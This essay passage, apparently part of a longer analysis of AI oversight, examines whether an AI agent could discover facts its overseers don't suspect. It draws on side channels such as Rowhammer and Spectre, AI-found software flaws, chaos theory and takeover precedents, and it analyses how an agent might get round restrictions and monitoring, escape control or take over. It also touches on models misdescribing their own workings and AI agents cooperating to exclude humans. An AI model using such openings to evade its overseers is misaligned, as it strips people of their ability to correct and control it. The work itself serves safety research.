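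These limits hold only if the laws behind them are correct, and people in the 10th century were also confident in their views about nature. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the present situation is different. *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) starts from what Carroll calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, so it specifies the range of energies and interaction strengths within which it applies. Once experiments have tested such a theory within some range, we can be confident that it will stay accurate there, even if a deeper theory replaces it elsewhere.

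Experiments have tested the Core Theory over a range that includes the conditions of ordinary life. Undiscovered particles and forces may well exist, but if one of them interacted with ordinary matter strongly enough to affect a chair, a brain or a computer, physicists should have produced or detected it already. Any that remain must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to affect such objects. Carroll concludes that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known, though there is plenty left to discover about dark matter, black holes and the Big Bang.

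Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a blog post, objects that leading thinkers in many periods would have claimed the same. The ancient Greeks probably believed they understood the physics of everyday life, and so did physicists after Newton. This is a fair warning about confidence, but it doesn't address Carroll's reason for being confident. Newton's laws gave no indication of where they would fail, and nobody had tested them on atoms. Nineteenth-century physicists also couldn't explain some ordinary things, such as why the Sun keeps shining. Carroll's argument could still fail if quantum field theory broke down under some everyday conditions, but nobody has found a sign of that. An agent is therefore very unlikely to have a workable plan that needs a new force of nature in an ordinary room.

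Carroll is clear, though, that the argument covers only the first kind of ignorance. His earlier blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), describes a "jagged and unpredictable frontier" in how the basic laws play out in complicated ways. *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers* goes further and says that no one will ever be able to derive the mechanism of the cell cycle from the laws, even in principle. One reason is that the laws describe how things change, but much also depends on how things happened to start.

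### The silence of the sky

The Fermi paradox provides another argument against large surprises. Many stars in our galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun, so if intelligent life is at all common, some civilisations should have had a very long head start on ours. Yet astronomers have found no sign of any.

If the laws of nature allowed something as powerful as faster-than-light travel, an older civilisation would probably have discovered it and could have spread much further, perhaps reaching us from other galaxies as well as our own. It would then be even harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Their apparent absence is therefore some evidence that nothing so powerful is possible, even for agents far more capable than humans.

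The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how likely it is that older civilisations have arisen in places from which they could reach us. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent, and that if they have, we would see signs of them with a probability of 50 per cent without the trick and 90 per cent with it. Then the chance of seeing no signs is 85 per cent without the trick and 73 per cent with it. Someone who had thought the trick as likely as not should lower its probability only to about 46 per cent. If they had been 99 per cent sure that such civilisations existed, they should lower it to about 18 per cent. Nobody knows which starting figure is closer to the truth.

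The evidence is also limited to tricks whose effects would be visible from very far away. If a civilisation a thousand light years from here had learned to make a radio out of a circuit board, we wouldn't expect to see any sign of it.

### Surprises inside the limits

Thompson's chip illustrates how many possibilities known physics leaves open. There are 2 to the power of 1,800 possible strings of 1,800 bits, a number with 542 digits. Each string specifies a circuit that obeys the Core Theory, and none could damage the chip. The program tested at most 250,000 of them. The laws ruled out none of these circuits, and Thompson couldn't tell from the laws which circuits could distinguish the two tones.

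Castle Bravo also stayed within physical limits. Conservation of energy capped the explosion at the energy stored in the bomb's materials, but that cap was at least the 15 megatons the bomb released. A designer who relied on it would have had no reason to move the ships further away. Limits of this kind are usually far above what an agent needs. Stealing a password takes very little energy, and misleading an inspector doesn't require breaking any physical law.

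The critic is right that unknown facts don't make everything possible, and that an overseer can dismiss some imagined powers outright. But this does much less to rule out the plans that the five-step argument needs, because most useful surprises don't break any known law. The first premise is better supported when it refers to unknown consequences of known physics than when it refers to unknown physics.

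Limits protect an overseer best when the agent has very little to work with. An agent with a gram of table salt and nothing else can't poison a city, however much chemistry it knows. An overseer who restricts an agent's energy, materials and connections can rule out whole classes of plans without imagining any of them. A well-made metal enclosure would have blocked the radio signals that Layzell's circuits picked up, even if nobody in the laboratory had thought of an evolved radio.

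It is hard to know what the agent has to work with. Layzell thought of the experiment as ten transistors and a set of switches, but the circuits also used the board they were on and the computers around them. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope stayed plugged in, because they used it as a path to earth. A metal box would not have isolated the circuits from the rest of the room, since a power cable would still have to pass through the side of the box. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering.

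## Security flaws that nobody had noticed

Layzell's circuits picked up radio signals by accident. In computer security, people look for such effects on purpose, and whoever finds one may keep it secret for years. Unlike the comparison between the 10th and 20th centuries, the field therefore offers cases where two groups of experts worked at the same time from the same documents, and only one group knew the important fact.

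### A cipher with unexplained tables

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, advised on the design. Anyone could read the finished cipher, including the eight tables of numbers it used to scramble a message, but IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain how they had chosen the numbers. In 1976 a Stanford group led by Martin Hellman found patterns in the tables that didn't look accidental. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them so it could read other people's messages.

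In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers that studies how small differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. It worked easily against FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese company had published three years earlier. DES, which was designed at IBM, resisted it surprisingly well, but even slight changes to its substitution tables made it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the DES designers, confirmed in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* that the IBM team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept this secret, because explaining the tables would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

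For about fifteen years, outside experts could study every detail of DES but couldn't tell what the tables were for, because they lacked the concept needed to understand them. They rightly suspected that the NSA knew something they didn't, but they guessed wrongly about how it had used that knowledge. An overseer may likewise see that an agent has done something deliberately without knowing whether it is a trap or a precaution.

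In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another general method, linear cryptanalysis. DES resists it less well, which suggests that the designers hadn't thought of it. In the end, DES failed because its keys were too short, not because of either method. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had complained about the key length before DES became the standard. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in under three days by trying one key after another. Outsiders had been able to judge this weakness from the start, because anyone can count the possible keys.

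### Correct programs on faulty hardware

Programmers assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it. The cell actually stores its value as a small electric charge, which leaks away and has to be topped up. If a program accesses one row of cells often enough, the neighbouring rows can lose charge faster, and some of their values may change. Memory chip makers had known for decades that cells could disturb one another, but they treated this as a reliability problem.

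In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers. In 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013, they could change stored values without accessing those values. The next year, researchers at Google showed that a program could use this effect, now called Rowhammer, to take control of a computer. The manufacturers had known about the effect, but outsiders were the first to publish how an attacker could use it.

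Manufacturers then added a defence that recharges the memory rows next to heavily used ones, but researchers found ways around it. Newer machines were nevertheless harder to attack. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *ρHammer* that the usual methods failed completely on Intel's recent Raptor Lake processors, but that a new method worked. Bruce Schneier (2026) describes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* how two independent teams used Rowhammer on Nvidia graphics cards to take over the whole computer. Both attacks required a protective setting to be off, as it normally is. A day later, a third team presented an attack that worked with the setting on.

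In January 2018, researchers made public a processor flaw called Spectre. Since the 1990s, fast processors have saved time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If a guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, so the program still gets the right answer. But the discarded work can affect how long later steps take, and an attacker can sometimes work out secrets from the delays.

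Chip designers knew that processors guess which instructions they will need next and run them early. Security researchers had known for years that the time a computation takes can reveal secrets. Yet it took about two decades for anyone to publish that attackers could exploit the two together to steal data. Two teams found the flaw independently in 2017, and it affected nearly every maker of fast processors.

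Spectre and Rowhammer both use a side channel, a physical effect through which a device reveals or changes something its designers did not intend. A reviewer who checked every line of a program would miss both, because the program itself can be correct. Similarly, an engineer who thinks of the cells on Thompson's chip as only on or off overlooks their effects on neighbouring cells.

### What a proof leaves out

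Formal verification is the strictest way to check a program. Engineers prove mathematically that the program always behaves as its specification requires, rather than testing it on examples, and a computer checks each step of the proof. A well-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, which is the core part that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved in 2009 that its code matches its specification, and later that it stops programs from reading one another's private data.

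These proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct, that another 1,200 lines start the machine properly, and that the hardware matches the developers' model. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions and gives the example of a cosmic ray changing a value in memory, in which case the proof no longer applies. Rowhammer lets an attacker cause the same kind of change deliberately.

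The proof about secrets also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could leak. "We know this not to be the case", the developers add, because the model leaves out timing. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where they worked, mentioned that the proof "doesn't cover timing channels" nearly five years before the public heard of Spectre. Spectre didn't refute the proof, because the developers had knowingly left timing leaks to measurement and testing.

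Such a list of assumptions helps an overseer narrow down where a surprise could come from, and checking a few assumptions is much easier than checking thousands of lines of code. The assumption that the hardware works as modelled also covers Rowhammer without naming it, much as the catch-all "a new colour" covers the green ball in Schipper's urn. But an overseer can't tell from that assumption how likely the hardware is to fail or how much harm would follow.

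Until recently, few people could afford such proofs. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had written proofs for parts of 123 widely used software libraries. The work took a few weeks and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that one bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read, so a separate program checked them.

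EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where data can enter the software. They guarantee that no input smaller than 64 megabytes will cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check at any of them. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than a hundred million digits, so testing could not cover them all, but the proofs cover every one, including inputs that no one has imagined. They therefore address unknown unknowns, as long as the danger lies within the model of the software that the proofs use.

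However, the model covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, under a simplified version of Linux. Even a program that never crashes can do something it shouldn't, such as show one customer's records to another. To rule that out, somebody has to think of the requirement and write it down. Metz points out in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?* that this is partly why verifying software is harder than verifying mathematics, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start to use a program. According to Inc. Russia, the software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests still found defects afterwards.

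Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how much it helps to know which rule to check. Researchers collected 21 old bugs in which a program broke one of its own unwritten rules, usually without crashing. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty code and asked it to find the bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found 11 of the 21 when it reviewed the code without being told the rule, and 20 when it was told. With another method, which involved writing informal proofs, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it.

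The model was equally capable in both conditions, so it found the extra bugs because of the added information. Some of that information may have helped by reminding the model of bugs it already knew, since many newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. But recall can't explain every discovery, because Claude Mythos 5.2 found, unaided, five of the nine bugs that no model recalled.

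### Old flaws that AI found

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those responsible for fixing it. In February 2026, Axios reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious zero-days in freely available software (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). Two months later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues announced in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that their new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands more, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It almost always found them without human help after the first request.

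The oldest flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker anywhere on the internet could have used it to crash any machine running the system. The flaw depended on a number meeting two conditions that seem to contradict each other, so a careful programmer might have noticed the possibility and dismissed it.

Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of less than $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that no one could have known in advance which run that would be. An attacker looking for this one flaw would have had to budget for the whole search. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was hundreds of dollars.

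Testing also missed a flaw in the video software FFmpeg. A programmer made the mistake in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a security flaw. Automated tests ran the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Neither ordinary videos nor the random ones that testers generated came close to the conditions that triggered it. A report that tests had covered that line millions of times would have been true, but it would have made the software look safer than it was. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would find the flaw hard to use for anything worse than a crash.

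These discoveries support the second premise of the five-step argument, that an agent can come to know facts its overseers don't suspect. Experts had examined OpenBSD and FFmpeg for many years, and the model found what they had missed without any new physics or secret documents. But most of the published flaws are of familiar types that a programmer would quickly understand, partly because the researchers looked for memory errors, which are easy to confirm. Differential cryptanalysis and Spectre were deeper surprises, because even experts had to learn a new kind of attack. It would be hard to test whether today's models could have discovered them, because both are already in their training data.

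The number of discoveries is also less certain than the headlines suggested. In April, Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic hadn't published the model's false alarm rate. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models. That makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but it is hardly reassuring, since more people could have made the same discoveries.

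Later evidence on false alarms is mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic's project and had examined 34 by November. He found no vulnerability in 19 and confirmed minor ones in six, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's public list also contained many duplicates, but after removing these and withdrawn reports, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 5,276 flaws that had passed validation.

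### Who gains from a discovery

A flaw is useful to an attacker only until the software's owner fixes it, so the same discovery can help either side. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as defenders did from earlier testing tools, but accept that attackers may have the advantage for a while.

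Repairs have been slow. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of 629 that they had fixed, about one in eight. Garrity counted only 217 fixes in the public list. On either figure, the maintainers of most of this software now know about flaws they haven't fixed. It is progress that these flaws are no longer unknown unknowns to them, but their users aren't protected until the flaws are fixed.

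News of a flaw can also help attackers before a fix is ready. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in a program that many websites use, and word leaks out while the developers are still working on a fix. Even if the rumour gives no details, attackers would then know that the program had a serious flaw to look for. The websites' owners would know it too, but until the fix arrived they could do little except restrict access to their sites.

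Defenders can also protect themselves from flaws they haven't found by limiting which parts of a program a stranger can reach. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for unnecessary openings in 25 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes one program in which two settings had conflicted for 21 years. An administrator who had set the server to require proof of identity could end up admitting everyone, with no warning.

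In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that strangers could reach even when the administrator had turned the feature off. The first repair left two gaps, which the next version closed. By then the developers had reduced the amount of code that strangers could reach before logging in by about a fifth. Someone who can't log in can no longer exploit any undiscovered flaw in that fifth. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic said that a defender who "reduces unnecessary attack surface" lowers the risk from all the unknown flaws in the code at once. Restricting an agent's materials and connections is the same strategy, and both work only if the defender knows what the restrictions leave open.

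### Cost and reliability

Some hardware engineers are exasperated when people cite Rowhammer and Spectre as proof that a clever enough attacker can always get in. They point out that the attacker usually has to run a program on the victim's own machine, and that the attacks are slow and unreliable. Eight years after the 2014 paper, they knew of no real attack that had used Rowhammer, though researchers had demonstrated it dozens of times under favorable conditions.

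The engineers are right that a possible attack may not be practical. Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt, and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out. Even if the attacker keeps trying until they succeed or are shut out, their overall chance of success is only about 9 per cent. An overseer who watches for failed attempts can therefore greatly reduce the chance that a method they have never heard of will succeed, provided the failures leave visible signs.

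But the absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. A thief who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to use Rowhammer. If defenders fix the easy flaws, the difficult ones will become more attractive. Estimates of difficulty can also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

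The best defence against many of these attacks is never to run a stranger's program. A bank can follow that rule on its most important server, but cloud companies run other people's programs as a business, and web browsers run code from almost every site a user visits. An overseer who asks an AI agent to write and test software also lets it run programs, which gives the agent access that an outsider would find difficult to get.

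## How an agent could learn such facts, and what they are worth

An AI agent can learn from what programs do when it runs them, and it can notice flaws in code that earlier readers missed. It could also combine facts that different people published separately, work out unnoticed consequences of common knowledge, or observe its own workings. In any of these ways, it may learn facts that its overseers don't suspect, as the second premise of the five-step argument requires. For the third premise to hold, acting on those facts must also bring a substantial advantage, and many new and surprising facts are useless.

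### Facts that nobody had put together

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome after reading two sets of medical papers. In this condition, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers tighten until the fingers turn white. One set of papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood with unusually sticky platelets, the cells that help it clot. The other reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other, and Swanson found nobody who had already suggested the treatment. Three years later, a trial with 32 patients found that fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's by itself, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

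Either group would have understood the idea as soon as they heard it. They missed it because nobody can compare every paper with every other. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, almost all of them useless in combination. An AI system that has read most of the papers has a better chance of noticing the rare useful pair, but it would still have only a hypothesis, as Swanson did until the trial.

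AI systems have also found answers that people had published and then forgotten. OpenAI's GPT-5 found solutions in old papers to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were listed as open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, made the embarrassing mistake of announcing that the model had solved them itself. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution, so GPT-5 had found results in his own subject that were new to him.

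Seven months later, another OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem that was still open. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI announced that its model had found arrangements that exceed this limit. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that they contain at least n^1.014 such pairs. According to an Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews, the proof introduced no new technique. It applied existing ideas from several branches of mathematics, so mathematicians already had the ideas they needed but had not managed to combine them.

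### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Computers constantly multiply matrices, for example to draw graphics and train AI systems. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. The answer has n² entries, so any method needs at least about n² steps.

According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices always takes eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. His method also speeds up the multiplication of larger matrices, because one can cut them into quarters and treat each quarter as a single entry. Doubling the matrices' width n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n to the power of about 2.81. By 2026 researchers had lowered this exponent to about 2.371, and many of them expected the best possible value to be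 2.

An OpenAI model proved in October 2026 that the best exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and proved in November that it is also at least 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes a trillion steps, a method with exponent 9/4 takes a billion, and one with exponent 2 would take 100 million.

The second proof starts from a different task, checking whether a list contains any repeats. A network of simple components can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains that an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many such networks into one. Repeating the compression would eventually give a network too small to do the task, which is a contradiction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 9/4 than by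 the prospect of proving any limit above 2.

The exponent was a known unknown, since researchers had been trying to find it for decades, though many expected a different value. The November paper also held another kind of surprise, because to reach its contradiction, the model had to prove that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had looked for a limit like this since the early 1970s, and Ryan Williams of MIT said they considered the problem essentially "a black hole". According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed the result when they read the paper. OpenAI had not announced it, and Zamir doesn't know whether anyone there had reviewed the work.

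The paper's opening summary mentions the result, so the model hadn't concealed it. OpenAI seems to have published an important discovery without recognising it. An overseer can therefore miss a fact that the agent has written down if nobody asks about it and the text is long and confusing, as Zamir found this paper.

None of this made computers faster. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the October proofs, notes that the original argument gives no practical matrix size at which the new method would be faster. Outside researchers also soon had their own proofs. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) shows how to construct the fast methods, whereas the original proved only that they exist. Someone who had secretly known the exponent a year earlier could have won bets against mathematicians but gained little else.

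Other consequences of known mathematics could be worth more. In October 2026 OpenAI also released a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that no method can solve certain problems quickly, and hundreds of papers had relied on it, as Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports. Most encryption relies on similar unproved assumptions about what computers can't do quickly. An agent that privately knew one of these assumptions was false could read messages their senders thought were safe.

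### Experiments, and what an agent knows about itself

Some facts don't follow from anything people have published, so an agent has to do experiments to learn them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei describes a powerful AI that could order materials, direct experiments and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Overseers who control the laboratory would have the same readings as the agent but might not know which readings matter or why.

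Experiments also take time that faster thinking can't remove. Thompson's search lasted weeks because the program had to try each circuit on the real chip. Suppose a project needs 50 week-long experiments in a row, with three weeks of thought after each, for a total of 200 weeks. An agent that thinks instantly still needs 50 weeks, so it is only four times as fast. If it can also choose better experiments and needs only ten, it finishes in ten weeks.

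An agent might also know things about itself that its overseers don't. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether AI models can detect changes in their own processing. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced in a model, added it during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

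Other results suggest that models know little about how they work. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared models' answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model, so there was no sign of privileged access. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

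In that case the researchers understood the model's method better than the model did, because they could look inside its network. Self-knowledge is therefore the weakest of these sources at present. It could become more useful if models learned to introspect reliably while their networks were still hard for researchers to interpret.

### Three frames of a falling apple

How much an agent can learn without experiments depends on how far thought can replace data. Yudkowsky thinks it can replace a great deal. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), an Earth full of Einsteins receives one picture every ten years from another universe, and by the third picture its physicists have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein fell far short of using evidence efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching a webcam would have invented general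 relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that the frames don't contain the necessary information. Newton's theory, which general relativity refines, holds that all masses attract one another. But a film of two falling apples shows them moving down side by side, with no visible pull between them. Correcting a slip in titotal's arithmetic, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space would take about 1.2 days to drift together. In ten seconds each would move about a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force.

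The superintelligence could equally well explain the fall by supposing that a gigantic mass lies just out of view, that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground simply pulls on everything. Choosing general relativity over Newton's theory is harder still. The classic evidence includes a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree a century, which astronomers needed telescopes and long records to detect. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass pictured in the post are computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity.

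In Yudkowsky's defense, he wrote only of a hypothesis, one that might rank below Newton's. A mind that had explored all of mathematics might well include curved space among its candidates. It might also reason that apples and grass need chemistry, which narrows the possible laws. titotal's example of computer graphics is a good reply to the chemistry argument, since pictures of apples can exist in a world without chemistry.

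Yudkowsky and titotal agree about more than it seems. Yudkowsky accepts that each extra bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and that data unconnected with a question can't help to answer it. Picking one theory out of a million equally likely ones therefore takes at least 20 bits, and a single webcam frame contains millions. They disagree about how many of those bits are relevant to gravity. Here titotal has the better argument, because a thousand more frames of the same apple would add almost nothing.

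But a real AI system would have much more evidence than an apple. It could read the results of centuries of experiments and observations, including those of Mercury and starlight, and titotal accepts that it would be far less constrained than the AI in the example. Yudkowsky also makes this more modest claim in his story, where the humans eventually read a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had. Swanson did the same with medical papers, so this does sometimes happen. It is not known how much more an agent could learn from published work.

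### Twelve bounces

Even when an agent knows all the relevant laws, thinking can't always replace data. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, shows this with a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle with gaps of length L between them. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

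Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns its path by 2θ. Now compare two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance db₀ apart. They hit the disk at angles that differ by dθ = db₀ / (R cos θ), so they leave in directions that differ by 2dθ. By the time they reach the next disk, at least L away, the distance between them is

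db₁ ≥ 2L dθ = 2L db₀ / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db₀

With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, 2L/R is 5, so any error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, has become 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

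Much more precise measurement improves prediction only a little. A player who knows the ball's starting position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Knowing it a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, raises that to about twelve. Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics, but that seems too strict for something as heavy as a steel ball. A rough calculation suggests that quantum mechanics would allow precision about ten million times finer, which would add only ten bounces.

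The weather behaves similarly. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that after about ten days, detailed forecasts are worse than guesses based on past weather at the same place. They suggest that human brains may also be partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods.

The usual answer is that an agent doesn't have to predict a chaotic system if it can avoid relying on one. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it, avoiding the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. Similarly, a builder can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but doesn't need to if the house has a roof. Chaos therefore rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but not plans that work however the details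 turn out. An agent can also correct its course as it goes, but it then has to stay in contact with whatever it is trying to control, and its overseers may be able to cut that contact.

Even if prediction has a limit, people may not have reached it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best volunteers predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They also beat professional intelligence analysts who could see classified information, so in this case better thinking helped more than extra data.

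### What a private fact is worth

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, partly because of facts that people haven't discovered. They expect the largest surprises where human understanding is weakest, so a superintelligence would find little new about steel bridges but a great deal to exploit in biology or the human mind. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the book as comparing the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

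Poorly understood subjects probably contain more undiscovered facts, but they are often poorly understood because they are hard to learn about. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* contrasts chess masters and weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, with clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts, who often don't. Without that feedback, people learn little from experience, and an AI system would face the same problem.

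An AI agent might get more feedback than a human researcher. Suppose one way of wording a request persuades 50 per cent of people and another persuades 51 per cent. A psychologist with 200 volunteers has almost no chance of detecting the difference. An AI system that could try each wording on 40,000 people would usually detect it. A system that talks to millions of people might therefore learn things about persuasion that no psychologist knows, if its developers let it learn from those conversations.

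Kraus mainly objects that intelligence is not the same as power. An agent that knows how to make a weapon still needs materials and a laboratory, and people can guard both. Kraus also doubts that even a superintelligence could develop new biological technology quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would simulate what it could, design things with wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but thinks that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still be very hard. Wide margins work better for some purposes than others. A builder who is unsure how strong the steel is can use twice as much, but using more of a molecule doesn't help a chemist who is unsure which one will work.

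Other agents could also reduce the value of a secret. Kraus points out that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there may be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might oppose it. Similar systems can often discover the same facts, as happened with many of the software flaws that Anthropic's model found. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI agents to cooperate and exclude humans. If the agents did, overseers couldn't count on one to reveal what another knew.

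AI systems may not need superior knowledge to defeat humanity. The blog Cold Takes argues that systems no more capable than humans could do so if their numbers and resources came to rival those of human civilisation. Hidden facts matter more for a single agent with few resources, because it has to make up for a large disadvantage, like the chess engine that starts without its queen.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

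People often use the Spanish conquests in the Americas to test whether a small group can overcome such a disadvantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that moderately better technology and a talent for strategy and diplomacy can be enough to take over a much larger society. An AI system might therefore not need to be overwhelmingly superior to take over.

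Many historians give the conquistadors less credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), stresses disease and the help the Spaniards received from local peoples. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples hostile to the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés at the siege of the Aztec capital, where smallpox had already killed a large part of the population. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, and Atahualpa's defeated opponents had good reason to welcome his capture.

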